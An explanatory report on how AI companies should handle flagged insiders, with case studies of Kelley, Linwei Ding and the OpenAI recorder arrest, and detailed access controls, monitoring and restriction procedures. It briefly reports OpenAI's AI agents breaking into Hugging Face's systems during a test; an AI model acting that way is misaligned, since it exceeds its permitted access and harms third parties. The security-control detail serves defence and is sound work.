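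Another objection is that the formula's inputs are guesses. The National Research Council advised against using numerical cost-benefit analysis to set polygraph policy, partly because the estimates were so poor. It also saw no scientific basis for measuring a laboratory's morale on the same scale as a slightly better chance of catching a spy. A formula doesn't settle how to weigh the two, and reasonable people disagree about it.

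This is a good reason to distrust a threshold of exactly 0.2 per cent, but it affects the difference between restriction and dismissal less. In the example there are 25 innocent people for each real threat, so an action is worthwhile when it averts more than 25 times what it costs an innocent person. For the restriction, that is more than $5 million. The computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $78 million by the estimate that RAND quoted, so most weight holders would easily pass this test. Dismissal would have to bring an extra benefit of $125 million, which is hard to believe when the company has already cut the person's access.

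Guessing L is more dangerous after someone has been flagged, because a manager who dislikes an engineer can always imagine a larger catastrophe. To prevent this, the company can set L for each kind of access in advance and use the same figure for everyone with that access.

Lost trust is harder to account for, because the formula covers each case separately and leaves out the effect on other staff. NPSA warns that excessive measures can alienate staff. Its study found disaffection in many insider cases, so a company that restricts people too readily may turn some loyal employees into threats, and others will stop reporting what they see.

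The company can include this in C. Suppose that 100 false restrictions make colleagues so reluctant to report that one more real threat goes unnoticed, at a cost of $100 million. This adds $1 million to the cost of each false restriction, which raises C to $1.2 million and the threshold to about 1.2 per cent. The 4 per cent alert still justifies a restriction, but the personal crisis, at 0.5 per cent, no longer does. On these numbers, a company shouldn't cut an engineer's access merely because she has told it about a debt or a divorce.

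### Brian Kelley

The FBI spent much of the 1990s looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, and for years it investigated the wrong man. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* identifies the man as Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who caught spies. Kelley had broken the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of working for Moscow, and somebody had warned the Russians about the investigation. Kelley says only about seven people at the CIA knew of it, and investigators ruled out everyone but him.

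But Hanssen, who had leaked it, worked at the FBI and was not among the seven. If the investigators had begun by allowing an even chance that the leak came from outside the CIA group, each of the seven would have started with about a 7 per cent chance of being the source. Clearing the other six would have raised Kelley's to only about 12 per cent, because most of the suspicion would have shifted to people outside the group. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considered the FBI's first choice of suspect understandable. But it found that the bureau was reluctant to consider itself as the source of the leaks, and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search.

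The investigators searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and gave him a polygraph test under a pretext, which he passed. His lawyer, John Moustakas, told CBS News that the team saw this as further evidence of guilt, reasoning that only a perfect spy could beat the test. An FBI agent then came to Kelley's door posing as a Russian officer and offered to help him flee the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and by Moustakas's account the team concluded that he had seen through the trick.

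If the lawyer's account is accurate, the team made an error of logic as well as judgement in treating Kelley's pass as a sign of guilt. If passing a test raises the probability of guilt, failing it has to lower that probability, and nobody would have cleared Kelley for failing. A pass is weak evidence of innocence. On the sensitive setting in the National Research Council's table, loyal employees pass about four times as often as spies, so a pass should cut the odds of guilt to about a quarter of what they were. Investigators can guard against this error by writing down, before each test, which result would count in the person's favour.

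In August 1999 investigators confronted Kelley at CIA headquarters with his hand-drawn jogging map of a park, which they believed marked the places where he left documents for the Russians. CBS News reported that about eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed he was telling the truth. The CIA still suspended him with pay for about a year and a half, and agents told his daughters, sisters, friends and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy*, a 2011 obituary in the Bend Bulletin, adds that he was told he might face a capital charge.

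David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the information pointed to the CIA and that he wouldn't have done anything differently. He added that the inquiry did eventually find Hanssen. The FBI identified him after buying a Russian intelligence file that contained a recording of the spy's voice, which somebody at the bureau recognised. The FBI exonerated Kelley, and he returned to the CIA to teach other spy-catchers about the mistakes in the case.

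Pay during the suspension made up for little of the harm to him, and a company that estimates C from salaries alone would miss most of that harm. The formula also leaves out the harm the mistake did to the FBI. When a theft has certainly happened, suspecting the wrong person leaves the thief at work. In 1999 Hanssen found the investigation in the FBI's own computer system, learned the name of the CIA suspect and began selling secrets again. He made his last successful exchange with the Russians in November 2000, more than a year after the confrontation over the jogging map.

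## What should happen in the first hours and days after a flag?

When a flag arrives, the company should log it, judge how urgent it is, preserve the evidence and limit who knows about it. It then has to choose between an open and a secret inquiry, decide whether to restrict the person's access temporarily, interview the person and set a date to review the case. The order matters because some of these steps can't be undone. A company can restore an engineer's access in a few minutes, but questioning her reveals the inquiry, and if she is guilty she can then start destroying evidence.

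### Logging the flag and judging its urgency

Suppose an engineer's account starts copying a model's weights at six on a Friday evening to a machine that doesn't normally hold them. The person on duty should log the time, the account, the two machines and the amount of data, and record any suspicion separately. An investigator can check the amount of data against the server's records, but "she is stealing the weights" is a guess, and later readers may take it for a fact if the log contains nothing else. If nobody logs the flag, the next one will appear to be the first, and the company won't be able to show afterwards what it knew and when.

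How long the company has to respond depends on how fast someone could transfer the weights out. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to cross a connection of ten gigabits per second, and about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Somebody therefore has to be on duty at night and at weekends with the authority to stop a transfer without asking a manager first. They can do this without accusing anyone, and an engineer who was only preparing a test for Monday would lose an evening's work.

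Most flags allow more time than this. The times below are suggestions, based on how soon each kind of harm could happen.

| What the flag reports | Time to a first decision on access | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer of weights under way | Minutes | Stop the transfer, then find out who started it |
| Work files in a weight holder's private account | The same day | Search older logs for similar transfers |
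| A suspicious device or act, with no known person behind it | The same day | Secure the place and check similar places |
| A weight holder's undisclosed work for another company | One or two days | Check what the person could copy and has copied |
| Debt, divorce or another personal trouble | A week | Talk to the person and offer help |

An undisclosed second job, for example, moves up the table if the engineer has just resigned, because she may try to take what she wants before her last day. A thief could also take the two terabytes over 100 days by sending 20 gigabytes a day, and no single transfer would look urgent. For flags about data, the first check should therefore cover at least the previous year of records as well as the event that set off the alert.

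### Securing the evidence and choosing how to investigate

Investigators should copy the relevant logs, door records and camera footage before anyone speaks to the flagged employee. Many systems delete old records automatically, and an employee who administers the logs could delete them, so investigators must store the copies where she can't reach them. The records can also help clear an innocent employee. If someone else used her account one evening, the door records may be the only proof that she had already gone home.

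At first, the only people who need to know are an investigator, a lawyer, whoever decides about access and perhaps one administrator. The company should keep a list of them, so that it can tell who was responsible if the suspicion leaks. But too much secrecy can keep the investigator from talking to the engineer's manager, who might be able to explain the Friday transfer in one phone call. The investigator can ask the manager which large transfers the whole team had planned for that weekend, without naming anybody.

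An open inquiry is usually better when the engineer reported the problem herself, or when she couldn't do much damage after learning of it. It lets her explain, which is often the quickest way to clear her. A secret inquiry makes sense when she could destroy evidence or warn an accomplice. But investigators then have to interpret her behaviour without asking her about it, as the FBI did for years with Brian Kelley.

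Investigators should read the logs before they interview the employee. They can then compare the employee's answers with what they already know, and an innocent person can respond to the evidence. Google's handling of Linwei Ding, the engineer who took files about its data centres, shows what can happen when the interview comes first.

### Linwei Ding's last month at Google

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the dates.

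| Date | What Ding did | Did Google know at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account | No |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing | No |
| 2 December | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Yes, by 8 December |
| 8 December | Told an investigator that the files were evidence of his work; signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Yes |
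| 14 December | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | No |
| 26 December | Resigned, with 5 January as his last day | Yes |

Around 29 December, Google learned of the presentation in Beijing, suspended Ding's network access and locked his laptop remotely. The Wire China attributes the discovery to a tip. Ding had kept his access for three weeks after the interview.

Google then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage from the entrance to his building also showed another employee scanning his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, which made him appear to be in the office when he was in China. Google had already been collecting the records behind both discoveries. According to the indictment, it logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and stored badge records in a database to analyse risks. An investigator who had searched the same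 records on 8 December could have found the older uploads before questioning him.

Instead, the investigator appears to have known only about the recent upload, for which Ding had an ordinary explanation. Only somebody who knew about the other thousand files could have used his signed statement to catch him in a lie. The interview did warn him, though. According to the US Department of Justice, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after the interview. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* adds that he downloaded them from his personal cloud account.

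Cutting Ding's access on 8 December would not have stopped that download, because the files had already left Google's network, but searching the logs earlier might have. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, eight days after Google found the older uploads and one day before his flight. At the same pace, finding the uploads on 8 December would have led to a search of his home on 16 December, about when he may have been making the copies.

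Most people who upload work files to a private account are not thieves, and Google had no good reason to dismiss Ding on 8 December. But searching a year of its own logs for similar transfers would not have harmed him, and it would have cleared him if he had been telling the truth.

The courts have since reduced the case against him. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out seven of the jury's 14 guilty verdicts, those for economic espionage. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

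The espionage counts failed over timing. According to the order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors had not proved what Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe", when he was uploading the files. Much of the evidence about his plans came from later in 2023. The theft was much easier to prove because he had left copies behind. Similarly, an AI company protecting its weights needs to know whether somebody is copying them, and it can usually act on that without knowing who the copy is for.

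### Watching or cutting access

Police and intelligence agencies sometimes leave a suspect in place and watch. They may learn who the suspect is working with, how stolen material leaves the building and what the suspect intends to do with it. They may also learn that they have the wrong person. Cutting the suspect's access ends most of these opportunities.

If a company watches a suspect without cutting her access, she may steal something in the meantime. For the flagged engineer in the earlier calculation, leaving her access in place has an expected cost of $4 million (a 4 per cent chance of a $100 million loss), while cutting it costs about $0.2 million. Watching her is therefore worthwhile only if it produces evidence worth about $3.8 million more than the company would get by cutting her access and then investigating.

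Now suppose that she handles only ordinary business documents, and that cutting off her access would prevent a $1 million loss if she is a real threat. Leaving her access in place then has an expected cost of $40,000, which is less than the cost of restricting her, so the company should keep watching even if it expects to learn very little. The chance that she is guilty is the same in both examples, but the amount she could take before the company reacts is different. Someone who can copy the weights could take all of them in that time.

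Monitoring can change the result if it blocks copying as well as recording it. If software stopped nine out of ten attempts to copy the weights, the expected cost of leaving her access in place would fall from $4 million to $400,000. Watching her would then need to produce extra evidence worth only about $200,000. These figures assume the software works against a skilled engineer who may have helped to build it, so a company should have its own staff try to steal the weights as a test before relying on the software in a real case.

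The company can often restrict the engineer's access and keep watching her at the same time. It can remove her ability to copy weights, leave her email, code access and building pass alone, and continue to monitor those. She will probably notice the change, but if the whole team loses the same permission for a week, she can't tell that it concerns her. The company can truthfully call this a review of the team's access, and may find permissions that nobody needed.

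Watching a flagged engineer could also protect other companies, because a thief who is convicted is less likely to get a chance to steal from them than one who only loses access. The calculation above leaves out this benefit because other companies receive it. Even so, it is hard to justify a $4 million gamble with the weights when 96 per cent of such engineers are innocent. The case for watching is stronger when the company has good evidence of wrongdoing but doesn't know who is responsible, because it has nobody to cut off.

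### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI was in that position when its staff found the recorder behind the television. Federal agents arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over it. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. The account below comes mainly from prosecutors' allegations.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that somebody installed the device in a meeting room on about 28 September and that staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper. The room had no camera at the time. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI copied the device's memory card but couldn't recover or decrypt any files. Other cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten different days in September. He had no permission to use the room, but being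 near it is weak evidence, since anyone with a desk nearby would be there just as often.

OpenAI began working with the FBI, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room. That afternoon it recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, according to court documents that Gioino cites, he left a bag in a printer room, and security staff found his identification and a second recording board in it. Five days of waiting produced much stronger evidence than the earlier footage. The wait also need not have done much harm, because OpenAI could hold sensitive meetings elsewhere once it knew about the recorder.

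Waiting was riskier than it looked, though, if the prosecutors' later claims are correct. They say the engineer's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also say his phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. Avoiding one room wouldn't protect conversations in the others, so a company that finds a device and decides to wait for its owner should first search every similar room.

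Security staff also took the second board out of the bag. Alfozan collected the bag from lost property around noon the next day and wrote to say that a credit card, about $500 in cash and several other items were missing, but he did not mention the board. If the board was his, he could now see that somebody had taken it, so the inquiry was no longer entirely secret. Agents arrested him three days later, on 9 October.

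OpenAI said it fired him the same day. Published accounts don't specify when it cut his access to its systems or whether he could reach any weights. If he could, the events of 5 October justified removing that access immediately, even if investigators still hoped to observe more. According to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*, OpenAI said it had found no indication that anyone improperly accessed or extracted weights, source code or customer data.

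On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, and on 27 October a grand jury indicted him on one count of intercepting oral communications. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors told the court in November they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse granted him bail of $1 million and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer.

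Infobae's *Un juez libera bajo fianza de USD 1 millón al ingeniero acusado* (2026) gives 8 December as the accused engineer's next court date and 20 January as the start of jury selection, which the defence wants to postpone. OpenAI had to decide about his access long before any of these questions were answered.

### Telling the police and regulators

The US Justice Department encourages companies to report suspected insiders early, and it noted Google's referral in the Ding case, according to *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026). McConnell's law firm advises companies on such matters, so it has an interest in their taking the risk seriously, but both recent cases support early reporting.

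The police can search places that a company can't. On 8 December, Google had only Ding's word that he had deleted everything. In January, FBI agents with warrants seized his devices and found the thousand files in his personal account. Police can also stop someone from leaving the country. Prosecutors say Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His lawyer disputes that he meant to flee and says Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) describes a former Twitter employee, accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

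A company should call the police when it has evidence of a probable crime, and sooner if the suspect may be about to leave or has probably stored the material at home. A debt or an unexplained login isn't enough. Reporting it would give the police nothing to investigate and would put an innocent engineer on record as a suspect.

If the company calls the police, the police will want evidence that stands up in court, and they may ask the company to leave the suspect's access in place while they collect it. The company should get any such request in writing, with an end date, and should decide for itself whether the suspect keeps access to the weights. Otherwise, it may leave the access in place for months because it mistakenly believes the police still need it.

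California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all deal with reporting incidents that involve advanced models. A flag alone doesn't establish that an incident has occurred, but the inquiry may uncover one, such as a copy of the weights on an outside server, and the company may have to report it before it knows who was responsible. Before the first flag arrives, the company's lawyers should list the reporting triggers and deadlines that apply. Investigators should also log when evidence first suggested that somebody had copied the weights, since a deadline may depend on it.

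### Setting a review date

Whoever makes the first decision on access should set a date for reviewing it. Two weeks is a reasonable limit for an interim restriction, because investigators can read the logs and hold an interview in that time. The restriction should then end unless somebody renews it in writing and gives reasons. Otherwise it can last for years simply because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it, which is roughly what happened to the CIA officers with unresolved polygraph results.

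A decision to leave access in place needs a review date as well. The company should bring the review forward if the person resigns, plans a long trip abroad or sets off another alert. Ding told Google's investigator on 8 December that he had no intention of leaving, then resigned 18 days later. That reversal was reason to reopen his case the same day, but he kept his access for three more days, until the tip arrived.

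## How is a person's access to weights cut back?

A company can cut one person's access to model weights quickly only if it already limits everyone's. An engineer who has worked on five teams may hold permissions on dozens of systems, including some her manager has forgotten, and whoever is on duty won't find them all in half an hour. Most of the work therefore has to happen before a concern is raised, through controls that apply to all staff.

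### Controls that make a quick cut possible

Least privilege, the rule that people have only the access their work needs, limits the number of permissions. It can't protect anything a person needs to access for their job, and it weakens as people change teams and keep their old permissions. Time-limited grants remove those old permissions, because access ends unless somebody renews it. If every grant lasts eight hours, an engineer whom a colleague flags at six in the evening will lose her access by two in the morning even if nobody acts. She could still copy files before then, so the company also needs a way to cancel a grant early.

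Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early post, recommends combining time limits with a colleague's approval. Under this approach, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and a person who needs to get in gives a business reason and asks a coworker to approve access for a limited period. This two-party authorisation stops one person from acting alone, but it fails if the two people are working together or if the approver approves the request without reading it. Approvers will do better if the request shows which files are involved and where they are going, and if the system, not the requester, picks the approver.

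Companies also need to keep few copies of the weights, because they can't withdraw access to a copy they don't know about. RAND's benchmark for the second of its five security levels requires companies to store weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. A lost laptop then contains no weights, but server administrators can still reach them.

Limiting how fast data can leave the secure environment makes weights slow to steal, because the files are large. If the company caps all outbound traffic at ten megabits per second, copying out two terabytes of weights takes more than 18 days instead of half an hour, which gives somebody time to notice. The cap does little to protect small files, such as source code or a page of notes on a training method.

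Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a machine has to decrypt them to use them, and its administrator may then be able to read them from memory. With confidential computing, the processor prevents this by keeping the memory encrypted and releasing the key only to software the company has approved. The company has to trust whoever approves the software, so approval should also require two people.

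The company needs logs to find out what a flagged person did before their access was cut, although logs don't stop anybody. Each system should send its entries immediately to a store that a separate team runs and that the person cannot edit. Somebody also has to read the logs, which the FBI failed to do in Robert Hanssen's case. It also helps to plant a decoy, a file that looks like model weights but contains nothing of value. Honest staff have almost no reason to open it, so an alert that someone has opened it is much stronger evidence than an alert about a late login.

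### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they use

Anthropic's safety policy web page (2026) still includes non-binding security plans from October 2024. The company planned to replace permanent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries the fewest permissions possible. Each grant would require a hardware security key, a justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, a central store for security logs, and decoy weights.

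Some of this was in operation by May 2025. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards for its more dangerous models.) The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers.

In the same month, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic still promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk", as quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. It could therefore meet its own standard even if a skilled administrator could take the weights,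 which is consistent with its later admission about such people.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. Once AI systems can do the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with maximal access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

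Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). It would use AI to search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor login, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. Models run in isolated environments that restrict outbound connections by default. The company screens and trains staff and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. In a document for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI also promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models and mentions "hardware-backed security", which could include confidential computing.

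OpenAI tightened these controls in August 2026, after some of its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company reconfigured its research environment, partly to reduce standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time).

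OpenAI's list of security measures doesn't specify how capable an insider the measures should stop. It also leaves unclear what "multi-party approval" means in practice. A second person might have to approve every use of the weights, or might approve an engineer only once, when she joins the team. Only the first arrangement would stop someone who became a threat after joining.

### A ladder of restrictions

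After a security concern is raised, the company should choose the lightest restriction that removes the danger. The table lists restrictions from lightest to heaviest, and each normally includes the ones above it.

| Restriction | What the person can still do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Everything | A weak flag about how the person handles data |
| A second approver for every sensitive action | All of her work, more slowly | An unexplained event, when the project can't spare her |
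| No direct access to weights | Write code and use models through an interface | A credible flag about a weight holder |
| No code-approval or administrator rights | Write code that others review | A credible flag about someone who could restore her own access |
| No internal models | Use email, documents and public products | Suspected misuse of an unfiltered model or of AI agents |
| No building or network access | No work at all | Strong evidence of theft or sabotage |

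An administrator who loses only her direct access to weights can restore it herself, so the company has to go straight to the restrictions in the fourth row.

In a milder form of the fifth restriction, a company that has two versions of a model with the same weights could move a flagged researcher to the more restricted one. She could still do most of her work and would mainly lose the dangerous uses. For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block a wider range of requests.

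The earlier estimate of $0.2 million for restricting an innocent engineer is reasonable for the restrictions in the middle of the table. Sending her home costs more, because colleagues will notice and draw their own conclusions, and she can no longer help explain the event that caused the flag.

### Removing one engineer's access

Ruth is a fictional engineer who can read the weights of her company's newest model. She can also approve other people's code, and she administers the machines that run the model. Two training jobs and three AI agents are running under her name, and she has a company laptop. Monitoring then shows that her account has sent several large files to an unknown outside address. Her manager can't explain it, and the company decides to apply the fourth restriction in the table while it investigates.

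Investigators have already copied the logs. A second administrator, who doesn't report to Ruth, then uses the systems' own records to list all her accounts, permissions, keys, open sessions, jobs and agents. He removes them in this order:

1. **Administrator rights.** With these, Ruth could restore any other permission, create a new account or switch off logging. The administrator also ends her open sessions, because some systems check a person's rights only at login.
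2. **Direct access to weights.** He cancels any current grants and replaces the shared passwords and keys that she knew.
3. **Code approval.** He also holds back changes that Ruth has approved but that are not yet in use, until another engineer has reviewed them.
4. **Agents and jobs.** He pauses the agents first, because they can take new actions without her. A colleague then checks what each training job reads and where it sends its results, and takes over the harmless ones. Stopping them all could waste days of computing.
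5. **The laptop.** The company locks it remotely, collects it for examination and lends Ruth another one with email and documents.

The first three steps should take a few minutes, and the company should preferably make them as a single change that it has prepared and rehearsed. Ruth will notice, so somebody should call her straight away to say that the restriction is temporary and explain what she can still use.

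Ruth's agents are easy to overlook, since they are neither people nor ordinary files. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August document, lists "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Under OpenAI's rule for its own models, when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit Ruth's agents. A company can pause a program on much weaker evidence than it needs to restrict a person, because restricting a person can damage their career.

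### Checking that the removal worked

A second person should check the work of the administrator who removed Ruth's access, because the administrator is likely to overlook the same things twice. The checker compares Ruth's remaining permissions with the original list and confirms that her account can't open a harmless test file stored beside the weights. Since Ruth was an administrator herself, the checker also looks for accounts, keys and scheduled tasks that she created in recent months. Most will be part of her normal work and will need a new owner.

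The checker should repeat all this the next day. Many companies use software that sets permissions automatically from team lists, and that software may restore access the administrator removed from Ruth by hand. The company should also keep an alert on her old credentials. If someone uses them later, it shouldn't assume it's Ruth.

Some evidence suggests that leftover access of this kind matters. For the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which routes into an AI company were open to attackers of different abilities. Exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees were among the routes they considered feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes. These findings are expert ratings, not a count of real thefts.

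Ruth's work also has to continue. Her manager gives each job to a named colleague and can truthfully tell the team that she is unavailable for the project this week. Ruth can answer written questions, which an innocent engineer will usually be glad to do. If nobody else can run her systems, the company has a weakness that it should have found earlier, for example by requiring staff in sensitive jobs to take holidays and rotate duties. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this at the fourth of their five security levels because irregularities may surface while the usual operator is away. Regular holidays and rotation would also make a two-week absence less unusual, so fewer colleagues would suspect Ruth of anything.

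The administrator should keep the original list. If the investigation clears Ruth, he can use it to restore within an hour everything she still needs, and she won't have to apply for each permission again.

### What a company cannot take back

Even after her access is cut back, Ruth still knows how the company built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data or a more efficient architecture. Their study, which RAND published in July 2026, draws on a workshop and later discussions with 20 experts. It identifies 44 ways an outsider could obtain these insights.

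Insights are harder to protect than weights because many are small enough to pass on in speech, which a limit on outbound data can't stop. Workshop participants said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Whether stolen insights are worse than stolen weights depends on who gets them. A criminal gang with a few powerful computers can use weights immediately, but could do little with a training method. A rival AI company has the computing power and engineers to apply the method, and can keep using it for every later model.

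Insights also lose value as the field advances. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If that trend continues, someone cut off for a year knows methods that need almost three times as much computing as the newest ones. After a two-week restriction, the difference is about 4 per cent. An interim restriction therefore barely reduces the value of what Ruth already knows, though it keeps her from learning more. The trend is an average, and a few insights stay valuable for years.

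The main defence has to be in place before a concern is raised. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people know all of it. At their second security level, teams have an informal rule to share research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company defines formal compartments and lists who may enter each one. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. The third-level lists alone would help in Ruth's case, because investigators could use them to see which methods she knew and estimate what the company might lose.

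Dismissing Ruth because of what she knows doesn't remove that knowledge, and it gives her a grievance and a reason to work for a rival. If the evidence against her is weak, the company is probably safer keeping her and giving her work that doesn't add to what she knows.

### The cost to research

Researchers complain that such controls slow them down, and security specialists don't really dispute this. Experts on both sides of the debate at the RAND workshop generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures were very burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that their first two levels impose little burden, that researchers begin to notice the third, and that the fourth and fifth would probably change how the whole organisation works.

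After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research environments. It paused some training for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that one large training run restarted only on 28 August. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. But OpenAI was mainly trying to contain AI models, in a hurry and after something had gone wrong. Its experience shows that adding security late is expensive, but reveals little about the burden of asking a colleague to approve access.

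A more extreme measure is to cut networks off from the outside world. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that this was feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The October update gives no figure for the slowdown.

Some controls have to reduce the risk of theft far more than others to justify their cost, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 200 people each request access to weights once a day, and that each request takes ten minutes of staff time in total. That comes to about 33 hours a day, or the work of four engineers, which costs about $4 million a year if each engineer costs $1 million. If a theft would cost $1 billion, as in the earlier example, the approvals have to reduce the yearly chance of one by at least 0.4 percentage points to be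 worthwhile. Now suppose that an isolated network makes 1,000 researchers 10 per cent slower. At $1 million per researcher, this costs $100 million a year, so the network would have to reduce the yearly chance of a theft by at least ten percentage points.

On these invented figures, it is easy to justify approvals but not isolation. The result changes if the cost of a theft includes harm to the public. A company whose weights were stolen would bear only a small part of the harm from a resulting biological attack, so it has too little reason to pay for the strictest controls. It may also fear that a rival without them will overtake it. A company weighing only its own interests will therefore tend to favour less security than the public would want. Anthropic gives a similar reason for addressing its strictest recommendations to the whole industry.

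Companies can reduce the burden of approvals by making fewer of them necessary. The copy-resistant interface that RAND proposed could eliminate many of the 200 daily requests. They should also measure how long people wait for an answer. Engineers who regularly wait an hour will start asking for longer and broader grants, and managers who want the work done will be tempted to approve them.

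## Who should decide about access, and how can the person answer?

The person on duty can restrict a flagged engineer's access in minutes, but people who neither raised nor investigated the concern should make the lasting decision, after hearing the engineer's reply. The US government has used similar procedures for decades for people with access to classified information, nuclear weapons, power reactors and dangerous pathogens. These systems allow access to be removed quickly on modest evidence, but differ much more in how the person can challenge the removal afterwards.

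### Four government systems

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, grants its own security clearances. *NRC Federal Register Notice of Changes 3* records that the agency amended its rules to fit Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information. Clearance decisions are meant to be a "comprehensive, common-sense judgment" that considers both favourable and unfavourable information, according to the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations. *10 CFR Part 10* lays out the steps. After a suspension and a notice, the person can request a hearing. The hearing examiner and then a review panel each make a recommendation, and a senior official makes the final decision.

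The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or the material for making them. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* requires a supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable to stop that person's nuclear duties immediately. Warning signs include an arrest, deceit, repeated money trouble and seeming unusually stressed. The supervisor must tell a management official within 24 hours. That official orders a temporary removal and must notify the person in writing within five business days. The official can reinstate the person or send the case to the site's senior federal manager, who alone can revoke the person's certification.

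The person then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge from another office. She can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the other side's. But she has to show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify taking her back, and the judge must ignore evidence that she has reformed since. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) lists this burden of proof among the department's clarifications that year. Either side can appeal to an under secretary.

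Civilian nuclear plants are a closer parallel for an AI company, because private companies run most of them and must judge their own employees. The eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues to a reviewing official at the company. An official who has reason to doubt someone's trustworthiness must withdraw or end that person's unescorted access during the inquiry. The same official chooses what to examine and makes the decision. Anyone whose access the official ends can learn the grounds, add information and ask for an "impartial and independent internal management review". The rules also cover people who could affect a plant's safety electronically from elsewhere, and many staff with access to weights also work with models remotely.

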